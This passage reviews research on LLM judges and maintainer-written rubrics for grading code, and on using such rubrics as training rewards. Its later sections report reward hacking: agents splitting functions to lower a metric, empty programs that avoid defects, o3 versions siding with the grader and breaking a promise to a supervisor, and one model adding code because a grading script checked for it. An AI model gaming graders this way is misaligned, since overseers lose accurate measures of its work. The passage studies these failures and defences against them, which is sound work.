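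Suppose five people rate a function 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives it a 3. The judge matches the median exactly, while any two of the people differ by 0.8 points on average. The judge looks far better than the people, although three of them gave the same score. A fairer test compares each person with the median of the other four. The average difference is then only 0.4 points, so half of the judge's apparent advantage came from comparing it with pooled ratings while comparing the people with each other.

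When He and colleagues applied this matched comparison to the real readability scores, the students' alpha was 0.40 and the model's was 0.28. With only 124 methods, the difference was not statistically significant.

The other two collections cover short code summaries and commit messages. The table shows how closely a single person and each kind of judge agreed with the pooled human scores. The newer models are Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. CodeVisionary and SE-Jury are multi-agent judges, which combine several verdicts into one. CodeVisionary's agents score the item separately and then negotiate, while SE-Jury combines the results of different judging strategies.

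| What people rated | One person | Best published judge | Three newer models | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of Java methods | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45 to 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.64 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Java summaries: adequate content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
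| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | −0.01 to 0.24 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The best published judge scored below the human baseline in every row and on the same three criteria for Python summaries. None of the newer judges beat it in more than four of the nine comparisons. The newer models may have been at some disadvantage because they ran with prompts other researchers had written for older models.

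Readability is the only row about the quality of the code itself, and both multi-agent judges did at least as well as a person on it. They ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model than the three that did worst. This might be a real strength, but the readability data are a weak basis for ranking judges. The raters were students, and their scores were not much closer to each other than to scores drawn at random from the same overall distribution. They also scored isolated methods, while a maintainer has to judge a patch in the context of a project.

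Model judges can also appear to outperform people on the items that people disagree about most. In code summaries where all three human raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median score was above 0.4, while agreement among the raters was close to zero. Selecting items on which the raters disagreed guarantees low agreement among those raters, but it doesn't limit how closely an outside judge can match their median. To test this explanation, He and colleagues treated one of the human raters as the judge and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater had about the same lead as the model, so the model's lead was not evidence of better judgement.

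### Stated rules and matters of taste

LLM judges have matched people fairly well on explicit requirements, which, unlike readability, have a written definition that raters can look up. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build whole programs from written specifications, some of which banned certain libraries or edits to particular files. Scripts caught the most obvious violations, and an LLM judge looked for the others.

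Several experts then reviewed the same submissions. On yes-or-no questions about whether a submission broke a rule, the judge agreed with the majority of experts 85.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.710. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 49% agreement, so the judge can't have done well just by giving the same answer nearly every time.

This 0.710 isn't comparable to the 0.23 for readability, which measures agreement among people and involves no judge. The nearest equivalents are the judges' scores against the pooled readability ratings, which run from 0.17 to 0.52, but those come from a five-point scale and a different set of people. Lu and colleagues also had their judge score readability, and its scores correlated strongly with the experts' scores. That correlation can't be compared with kappa, because a correlation can be strong even if the judge scores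 every program two points too high. They also don't report how often a single expert agreed with the majority, so there is no human baseline for their judge.

The evidence still favours giving judges stated rules where possible. A judge can check whether a program edits a protected file by looking for the edit, but it has no comparable way to check whether a name is clear. This is also one reason to use rubrics that maintainers write for each task. Judges could be especially useful for explicit conventions that are hard to check with a script, such as some of the contributor rules that Dang and colleagues had to leave out.

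But a language model can judge a quality poorly even when people agree about it. The human raters in the commit-message data agreed well about how accurately a message described a change, but every model judge scored clearly below them.

### Mathlib, where every version already builds

Mathlib is a good test of whether judges can recognise code that is ready to merge, because Lean has already checked the proofs. The library has more than 1.9 million lines of code from over 500 contributors. According to the roadmap that Xie and colleagues cite, slow review is the main limit on its growth, with about 300 pull requests waiting and a typical wait of around two weeks.

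A Mathlib reviewer considers much more than whether a proof is valid. A contributor might prove a fact about whole numbers that the library already contains in a more general form, or put a useful result in a file where nobody would look for it. Xie and colleagues drew eight criteria from the project's guides for reviewers and contributors:

- names and style
- documentation
- organisation within the file
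- choice of file
- imports and dependencies
- readability of the proof
- fit with the surrounding library
- generality, and overlap with existing results

They then collected 15,895 versions of pull requests, all of which had passed the project's build checks. A version counted as ready if Mathlib accepted it, and as unready if the contributor later revised it or the pull request closed without a merge. About 82% of the unready versions were early drafts of pull requests that Mathlib eventually accepted.

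The judges had to label each version as ready, not ready or uncertain. In the first of three stages, they received the changes, the affected files and summaries of Mathlib's guidelines. The second stage added the results of automated checks, such as linter warnings, and the third added the pull request's title and description. The judges never received the reviewers' comments.

The best-performing judge was Codex with GPT-5.4, which could search a copy of the library. It judged 500 ready and 500 unready versions at each stage. With the fullest context, it recognised 92.0% of the ready versions but only 12.0% of the unready ones. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

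| Codex's verdict | Ready versions | Unready versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | 460 | 415 |
| Not ready | 23 | 60 |
| Uncertain or unusable | 17 | 25 |

A standard way to combine the two rates is to add them and subtract one. The share of ready versions that the judge recognises is its sensitivity, and the share of unready ones is its specificity:

```
sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.92 + 0.12 − 1 = 0.04
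```

A perfect judge would score 1. A judge that ignored the code and answered "ready" 92% of the time would recognise 92% of the ready versions and 8% of the unready ones, and would score 0. Codex scored only slightly above 0.

The score is a little harsh, because Xie and colleagues counted every "uncertain" answer as an error. But a project that merged only the versions Codex called ready would still accept 83% of the unready versions, along with 92% of the ready ones. A version that Codex called ready had a 53% chance of being ready, compared with 50% for one picked at random. Its "not ready" verdicts were correct 72% of the time, but it gave only 83 of them in 1,000 cases.

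More context did not help, since Codex did about as well at the first stage as at the third. It also gave each version a numerical score for readiness, and these scores were somewhat more informative than its verdicts. In a randomly chosen pair of one ready and one unready version, the ready one had the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 recognised 38.0% of the ready versions and 12.0% of the unready ones. About 44% of its answers were unusable, many because it exceeded a five-minute limit, so these figures are hard to interpret.

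Xie and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning setting at "none", so the experiment is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do with time to think. The labels are also imperfect, because a contributor may have revised an acceptable draft to improve one comment, or abandoned a good one for lack of time. When the researchers examined 30 pull requests that Mathlib never merged, they found a documented technical concern in 20. In 15 of those, the concern applied to the version being judged and appeared in the material that the judges received.

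No Mathlib experts attempted the same task, so nobody knows how well a person would do without the discussion. The maintainers in METR's study, who rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, might not have scored very highly either. But a person would probably not have judged 83% of the unready versions to be ready.

A model can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Xie and colleagues compared the explanations for 12 correct "not ready" verdicts with the reviewers' objections. Codex found the real problem in two of its three cases and part of it in the third. Claude Code found part of the problem in all three of its cases. The other six verdicts came from smaller models, and their explanations were unrelated to the reviewers' concerns.

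### Verdicts that change when the code does not

Judges also respond to things other than the code. Zhao and colleagues gave three models pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was better. They then kept the code the same but added a short note to the prompt about each answer. One note described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as the unrefined draft.

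The table shows how often two of the judges picked the correct program in code-generation tasks. The first is Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model that runs on a researcher's own hardware. The second is a GPT model whose version the paper does not give.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen, correct answer first | Qwen, correct answer second | GPT, correct answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 80.0% |
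| It is a refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 89.2% |
| Its tone is confident and constructive | 92.6% | 8.4% | 88.9% |
| It is extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 70.0% |

The notes about refinement and tone made Qwen choose the first answer almost regardless of the code. Its accuracy rose when the first answer was correct but fell sharply when that answer was wrong, so the notes did not make Qwen a better judge. The note about length pushed it towards the second answer.

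GPT's scores moved in the same directions but much less. Its largest drop was on tasks about writing tests, where a note that the correct answer included "rich formatting and engaging trivia" cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy may therefore have risen with the favourable notes only because it tended to choose whichever answer was praised.

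The order of the answers mattered even without any notes. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when the correct answer came first, while Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size, did better when it came second. Since the effect of order varies between models, the usual precaution is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and trust the verdict only if it stays the same.

These experiments tested judgements of correctness, and two of the three models were very small. Judgements of design could well be more vulnerable. In Qwen3-4B, the notes tended to have larger effects on harder tasks, where the code gave the judge less evidence, and design questions often give a judge little evidence too. Coding agents also write their own pull request descriptions. An agent that routinely calls its work a careful refinement adds this kind of note, whether or not anyone intended it,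 so a project has some reason to show the judge the code without the description.

### AI reviewers on GitHub

Many projects already let one AI system review another's work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures that AI coding and review tools leave. They identified about 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had comments from at least one AI reviewer.

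The number of such pull requests grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. The true totals are higher, because many agents leave no reliable signature. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb excluded 1.7 million further candidates, nearly all of which had only a suggestive branch name as evidence.

In most cases the same product wrote and reviewed the code. GitHub Copilot reviewed about 96% of the Copilot pull requests that received any AI review, while those written by Claude Code and Cursor went almost entirely to other companies' AI reviewers. Self-review is a concern because language models may rate output that resembles their own more highly, and may miss faults in review that they also missed when writing the code. Using a different product for review may not remove these risks, since two products can run on the same underlying model.

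Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left about 60% more comments per pull request on their own product's work than on other products' work, so the records don't suggest that products simply approve their own work. Most of the difference came from a few pull requests with a great many comments, though, and the pull requests in the two groups may differ in size and subject.

AI reviewers comment on structure as well as bugs. CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, labels many of its comments by type. On Claude Code's pull requests, 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments suggested restructuring code that already worked, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. The labels are CodeRabbit's own, and the agents may receive different kinds of task, so the difference does not establish which agent writes better code.

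These figures don't measure whether the reviews were right. Research that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite found that developers accept only a minority of CodeRabbit's suggestions, and that projects adopt AI suggestions far less often than human ones. A low acceptance rate might mean the comments are wrong or trivial, but developers also ignore good advice when they are busy. The records omit human reviews, so some of these pull requests probably had a human reviewer as well.

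### Calibrating a judge from the fate of past patches

A team can try to improve a judge by adjusting its prompt until its verdicts match known good and bad patches. Labelling those patches by hand is expensive, and the labels become less relevant as the coding agent changes. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, describe a system at Meta that uses outcomes the company already records, such as whether tests passed or whether developers merged a change. It works in five steps:

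1. The system collects past changes with their outcomes.
2. A second model, the teacher, reads what the judge will read, plus the outcome. It explains the outcome from the code, or sets the change aside if it can't.
3. The judge grades the remaining changes, and the system compares its verdicts with the outcomes using Scott's pi.
4. For each disagreement, a language model proposes changes to the judge's prompt. It has to pair every new reason to fail a change with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything.
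5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 up to five times, then picks the prompt that does best on a separate set of changes.

The first trial of steps 3 to 5 used test results as the outcomes. The judge could not see the tests, but it could compare each patch with the one the company had used. On 85 new tasks, the judge's agreement with the tests rose from 0.36 to 0.60. The share of faulty patches it caught rose from 50% to 64%, and it raised fewer false alarms.

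Without the company's own patch to compare with, the calibrated judge caught only 5 of 13 faulty patches on a similar set of tasks. The teacher could not explain 12 of the 13 failures even though it knew the outcome, because the code looked correct and only the hidden tests exposed the fault. Two teams of engineers, who spent about five minutes on each patch, did no better. One missed 33 of 36 faulty patches and the other missed 32. Better prompts can't solve this, because the judge needs information that the patch doesn't contain.

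Whether developers merged a change is closer to what a judge of quality should predict, but it is a noisier label. Shahidi and colleagues studied an agent that submits changes to make programs faster. The teacher could not explain the outcome for 60% of the changes that developers abandoned after review, compared with 5.5% of those they merged. Reviewers' comments showed that many of the unexplained changes were duplicates, had been replaced by other work, or had been closed for inactivity by a clean-up program. A judge trained on all of these labels would partly learn to predict events unrelated to the code.

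The teacher removes only some of the noise. In a test with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed, the teacher set aside 13 of the 24 good changes mislabeled as abandoned, but kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes mislabeled as merged. It would probably also keep bad code that developers merged by mistake, and the judge would learn to approve more of it.

The recalibrated judge then graded 43 recent changes that had not been used to rewrite its prompt, although 26 of them had been used to choose the final version.

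| | Old judge | Recalibrated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with outcomes (Scott's pi) | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Merged changes that it passed | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Abandoned changes that it failed | 11 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

Agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on the 17 changes that the authors had kept entirely separate. The 95% interval for that gain is wide, from 0.00 to 0.74, because there were so few changes.

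Nearly all of the improvement came from passing more good changes, which the team wanted because it aimed to avoid losing useful work. The judge was hardly better than before at rejecting bad code, and it still passed almost half of the changes that developers later abandoned.

Calibration also becomes outdated as the coding agent changes. On 16 older changes, mostly from earlier versions of the agent's workflow, the old judge's agreement was 0.50 and the recalibrated judge's was −0.02. A team that replaces its coding agent every few months would have to recalibrate about as often, and each time it would need enough new outcomes to tell whether the judge had improved. The changes that the teacher sets aside could also show the team where a judge lacks the necessary evidence and a person should review the code instead.

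## Maintainers' rubrics as graders and as training rewards

LLM judges do better with explicit criteria than with general questions about quality, and a project's maintainers know best which criteria matter. In June 2026, the company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for deciding whether the maintainer would merge a patch. The first version has 150 tasks. Their descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to use the code and the project's guidelines to work out much of what the maintainer wants.

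### How a rubric grades a patch

Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed even one of them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

A rubric for the odd-cent fix in the bill-sharing application might look like this. For simplicity, only the criteria that aren't blockers carry weight.

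| Criterion | How to check it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to the total for several bills | Hidden tests | Blocker |
| The existing tests, build and linter pass | Commands | Blocker |
| The agent's new test fails on the old code | Run that test on the old code | Blocker |
| Only the billing module and its tests change | Limits on files and lines | Blocker |
| Screens call the shared function instead of copying it | LLM judge | 3 |
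| Names follow the project's style | LLM judge | 1 |

A patch that misses only the last criterion scores 3/4. A patch that meets all the other criteria but reformats thirty unrelated files scores zero.

The third criterion catches new tests that can't show the patch fixed anything because they also pass on the old code, such as a test with 900 cents and three people. *Merged, Not Measured* found this problem in most of the merged performance patches that came with tests. An agent could still get around the check with a test that only imports a function added by the patch, which fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist there.

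Scope limits can restrict a patch to certain files or cap the number of lines. An LLM can also check that a change stays inside one function.

Hidden tests often reject working patches over details such as a function's name. Cognition built a tool that uses a language model to adapt the tests to the patch before running them. If the agent names its function `divide_bill`, the adapted test calls `divide_bill`. But the model could also remove a real requirement, as probably happened with some of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen.

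### Two patches that print the same warning

One FrontierCode task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints the prefix `warning:` to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The function returns the channel so the caller can add the rest of the warning. The agent then has to use `LOG_WARNING()` for every warning in the codebase.

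Warnings that run over several lines cause the trouble. Here are two ways to write one, with messages from the bill-sharing application:

```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This bill has no currency.\n"
              << "Amounts will appear in cents.\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This bill has no currency.\n";
std::cerr     << "Amounts will appear in cents.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print exactly the same text. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, which failed a blocker.

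The second version works only because `LOG_WARNING()` happens to write to standard error. If a developer later makes it write to a log file, the first line of the warning will go to the file and the second will still appear on the screen. In Parnas's terms, the calling code depends on a decision that the function should hide.

One maintainer chose to make this criterion a blocker, which reduces an otherwise good patch's score to zero. Another maintainer might have asked for a quick correction or accepted the patch, since the task description doesn't say how to write a multi-line warning and the fix takes a few seconds. METR's maintainers disagreed with some past merges in their own projects, so some of FrontierCode's zeros probably reflect one person's strictness.

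### Attacking the rubric before using it

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, also looks for ways to cheat the tests. For the bill splitter, a bad solution might return `[334, 333, 333]` whenever the total is 1000 and leave everything else broken. If it passes, the author adds tests with other totals.

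The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, such as one that charges the odd cent to the last person. If this solution fails, the rubric is too strict, unless the task description specifies who should pay the odd cent.

In the last step, calibration, the author writes four solutions of different quality, aimed at scores between 0 and 100%, and checks that the rubric spreads out their scores. This is necessary because a rubric has to put working patches in a sensible order, while tests only have to separate them from broken ones. A senior contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and most tasks go through several rounds of revision.

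Cognition says that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than its competitors, but in one place this refers to wrongly accepted patches compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another to all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks. A more useful test would be how often a second maintainer of the same project agrees with a rubric, but Cognition's announcement gives no figure for this.

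### Scores from June to November 2026

At first, the best model on the 50 hardest tasks was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored only 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. On all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%. Each figure is an average of five runs at the model's best reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5 came out in the same month, and The Decoder reported that it scored 29.3% on the 50 hardest tasks.

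Version 1.1 allows agents ordinary use of the internet but gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, describes a harder version of the benchmark. Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should infer without being told. For example, if an issue reports a fault in one part of the code and a related part has the same fault, the agent should fix both.

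| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Larger tasks and stricter blockers could explain this, but the gap would also have grown if some developers had tuned their models to the older version. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best score in the company's comparison.

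Criteria for quality can also change which model ranks first. Senior SWE-Bench, another benchmark with rubrics for each task, reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one that also counts design preferences and a judge's rating of taste. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%. Fable 5's rate fell much less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, which put it first. METR had found a similar weakness in GPT-5.

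### Cheaper rubrics for everyday work

FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. That makes sense for a benchmark, because the tasks can be reused for every new model, but a project cannot spend that long preparing to review a small fix. The scores can still help a team choose an agent, and the criteria can suggest what its reviewers should look for.

Outsiders also have to take the scores largely on trust. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents other researchers from checking the rubrics. The company sells Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents. Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, helped build FrontierCode, and he praises Fable 5's work inside Devin in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026).

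A language model can write a rubric for far less. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted a method from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026). It has two steps:

1. An agent explores the repository as it stood before the change and writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. Any correct solution should be able to meet them.
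2. A judge reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, but not the repository or the weights. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets.

The number of criteria grows with L, the number of lines changed in the project's own fix:

```
criteria = min(60, round(8 + L / 12))
```

The fix for the odd cent removes two lines and adds two, so it would get 8 criteria, while a fix of 240 lines would get 28. Writing a rubric cost a median of 25 cents, and judging one patch cost half a cent.

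Gerek and colleagues tested the method on 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. When a patch that passed the tests was randomly paired with one that failed on the same task, the passing patch had the higher rubric score about 83% of the time. Ranking the 15 systems by the rubric scores of their failing patches alone gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by test results.

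This is good evidence that the rubrics measure roughly what the tests measure, so they could help a project that has few tests. The comparison can't show much about maintainability, because it treats the tests as the right answer. Among patches that passed, those resembling the project's own fix also scored higher, so the rubrics probably penalise some valid alternatives. The instructions also give tests and changelog entries the lowest weight, whereas METR's researchers counted missing tests among the main reasons a patch was not ready to merge.

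### When the score becomes the goal

A rubric or metric can be a fair guide to code whose author never saw it, and a poor guide once someone works to raise the score. The toy program used earlier to explain erosion shows why. It scored 0.87 because its function `handle_command` had a complexity above the threshold of 10. An agent told to lower the score could cut the function in two:

```python
def handle_command(text):
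    ...  # the first five branches
    return handle_command_2(text)

def handle_command_2(text):
    ...  # the other six branches
```

The two halves have complexities of 6 and 7. No function is now above the threshold, so erosion falls to zero, but the design is no better. A developer looking for a command has two functions to search and can't tell from their names which one contains it.

| Version | Highest complexity | Erosion | Adding another command |
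|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 0.87 | One more branch in a long function |
| Cut in two | 7 | 0 | One more branch in the second half |
| One short function for each command, listed in a table | 4 | 0 | A new function and a new line in the table |

The third version is a real improvement, but it gets the same score as the second. Cutting the function is easier, so an agent that optimises the score has no reason to do the extra work that the third version takes.

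Choosing the highest-scoring option causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose a patch's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A patch that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average, with luck accounting for the other point. For the same reason, a company that uses one benchmark to pick the best of many model versions will overestimate the winner, even if no model has trained on the tasks. FrontierCode is already a target for this kind of selection, since Anthropic cited its result when launching Fable 5.

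Training makes the problem worse, because an agent can learn errors that recur. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

```
score = true quality + bias + noise
```

The bias term covers anything the judge consistently overrates, such as length or a confident tone. Unlike noise, bias doesn't average out over many attempts, so an agent can raise its reward by producing more of whatever the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

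### Rewarding clean static analysis

There is still good reason to reward quality, because a reward based only on tests treats all passing patches alike. If a rubric gives four passing patches 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the model learns to prefer the first and avoid the last.

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, took their quality score from static analysis tools, using a list of weaknesses from CISQ, the consortium behind ISO/IEC 5055. Each finding adds between 0.5 and 10 to a total W, depending on its severity:

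```
quality = 1 / (1 + W)
reward  = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests passed + 0.5 × quality
```

Three small models trained with this reward were compared with versions trained without the quality term. On new problems, Qwen 2.5 3B had a quality score of 0.88 with the term and 0.77 without it, and it passed 69% of tests instead of 57%. People who compared the two versions' code without knowing which was which preferred the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 pairs. This preference matters more than the quality score because the raters were not using the analysis tools.

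The smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, also wrote cleaner code, but its share of tests passed was only 0.22 instead of 0.31. The formula may be partly to blame:

| Program | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all the tests, no findings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fails all the tests, no findings | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Passes all the tests, one finding of medium severity | 0.29 | 0.64 |

A clean program that doesn't work scores higher than a working one with a single moderate flaw. FrontierCode's rule, which gives zero to any program that fails a blocker, would prevent this.

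Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. In early experiments they rewarded only the absence of detected defects, and the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no defects to detect. They then added the share of tests passed to the reward.

Including tests in the reward stops an agent from submitting nothing, but it doesn't make the quality score accurate. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies and then compared ten techniques for improving code, giving each the same number of model calls. The baseline generated several programs and kept the highest-ranked one, with the ranking based partly on static analysis. Fine-tuning beat this baseline only on the number of static analysis warnings, as did a feedback loop in which the model revised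 its code in response to those warnings. An LLM judge rated the loop's code below the baseline's for every model.

Kadam also tried 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Only one technique clearly beat the baseline on the quality it was meant to improve, and chance alone would produce about two such wins. Most of the tests used short, self-contained functions, so they might miss techniques that help agents in large repositories.

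### Rewarding what a rubric lists

A rubric can cover more than static analysis can, and researchers have used rubrics as rewards since at least *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). That paper sorts criteria into essential, important and optional, with a further category for common mistakes. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. Its rubrics can specify which functions should change and how, and can also cover whether the agent wastes steps on useless checks. A rubric that specifies which functions should change may mark down a good solution that changes different ones.

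The best measurements of how models game rubrics come from medical and scientific questions, not code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model using one judge's grades as the reward. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but that all three panel members rejected.

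| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Typical errors were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or crediting a point that the answer only implied. A judge of code could make the same mistakes. Given the criterion "raises an error for zero people and tests this", it might accept a patch that raises the error but doesn't include a test for it.

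A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel of three models used the rubrics and preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions. When the panel compared the answers without rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual accuracy.

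Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics contain. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should include, and less than 9% on things to avoid or on checking that statements were true. They didn't test this by changing the rubrics, but the explanation is plausible. A rubric that gives credit for documentation, error handling and tests would likewise encourage a coding agent to add more of all three, including redundant checks like those METR found in the stdlib-js patch. FrontierCode's limits on scope discourage such additions.

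### Models that write for the grader

An agent that games a rubric has learned tricks specific to that rubric. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. On most tasks this looks the same as trying to write good code, so test results can't distinguish the two.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their graders:

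1. They took a version of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. For example, the grader might like list comprehensions, Python's compact way of building a list, while users like ordinary loops.
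3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured how much their style differed.

A model that follows users' preferences should write loops in the first case and comprehensions in the second, while one that follows the grader's should do the reverse.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this with four versions of o3, from early to late in training, and with two other style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed much less during training when the documents instead contrasted users' preferences with those of OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to everyone's preferences.

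In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite.

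These were unfinished versions of an older model, and their growing tendency to side with the grader was clear in only two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The invented documents may also have made the grader's preferences unusually prominent in the models' reasoning. Still, the style choices resemble those a code rubric would cover. If later agents behave the same way, they may follow a maintainer's preferences on a benchmark, where the task looks like a test, but write differently in ordinary work.

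Some versions of o3 also looked for the grader. In one published example, the model found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant text-processing code because the script checked for it.

### Partial remedies

The simplest precaution is to remove obvious opportunities to cheat. For the model described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers deleted later commits from the training repositories and graded each patch in a separate environment. When a patch passed the tests, a second judge checked for signs of cheating, and any patch it flagged got zero reward. This judge is part of the reward, though, so training still favours tricks it misses.

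Developers can also repair a rubric before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this automatically, while FrontierCode does it by hand, through attempts to pass the rubric with bad solutions.

During training, a team with twelve criteria for good patches might reward eight and use the other four only for monitoring. If the score on the eight keeps rising while the score on the four falls, the agent is probably gaming the reward, and the team should stop training or change the reward. The four become less useful for monitoring if the team repeatedly uses them to choose between models, because it is then selecting models that score well on them. They may also miss the same problems as the other eight if one person wrote the whole list.

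In a related method, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion would raise the reward less reliably. They trained Qwen models on medical and science questions and had a stronger judge grade the models' answers to questions from other sources. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's science scores for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. With half the criteria left out, they peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%, a smaller decline. In the smallest model, leaving out half the criteria made no difference to the average medical score late in training.

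Fresh human labels are the most direct check on whether quality has really improved. Patches that maintainers graded last year contain only last year's faults, so if an agent has since learned to cut long functions in two, a team can't detect it from the old labels. The calibration of Shahidi and colleagues' judge at Meta became outdated in a similar way. A blind comparison like Robeyns and Aitchison's needs only a few hundred judgements, but a team would have to repeat it as training continued.

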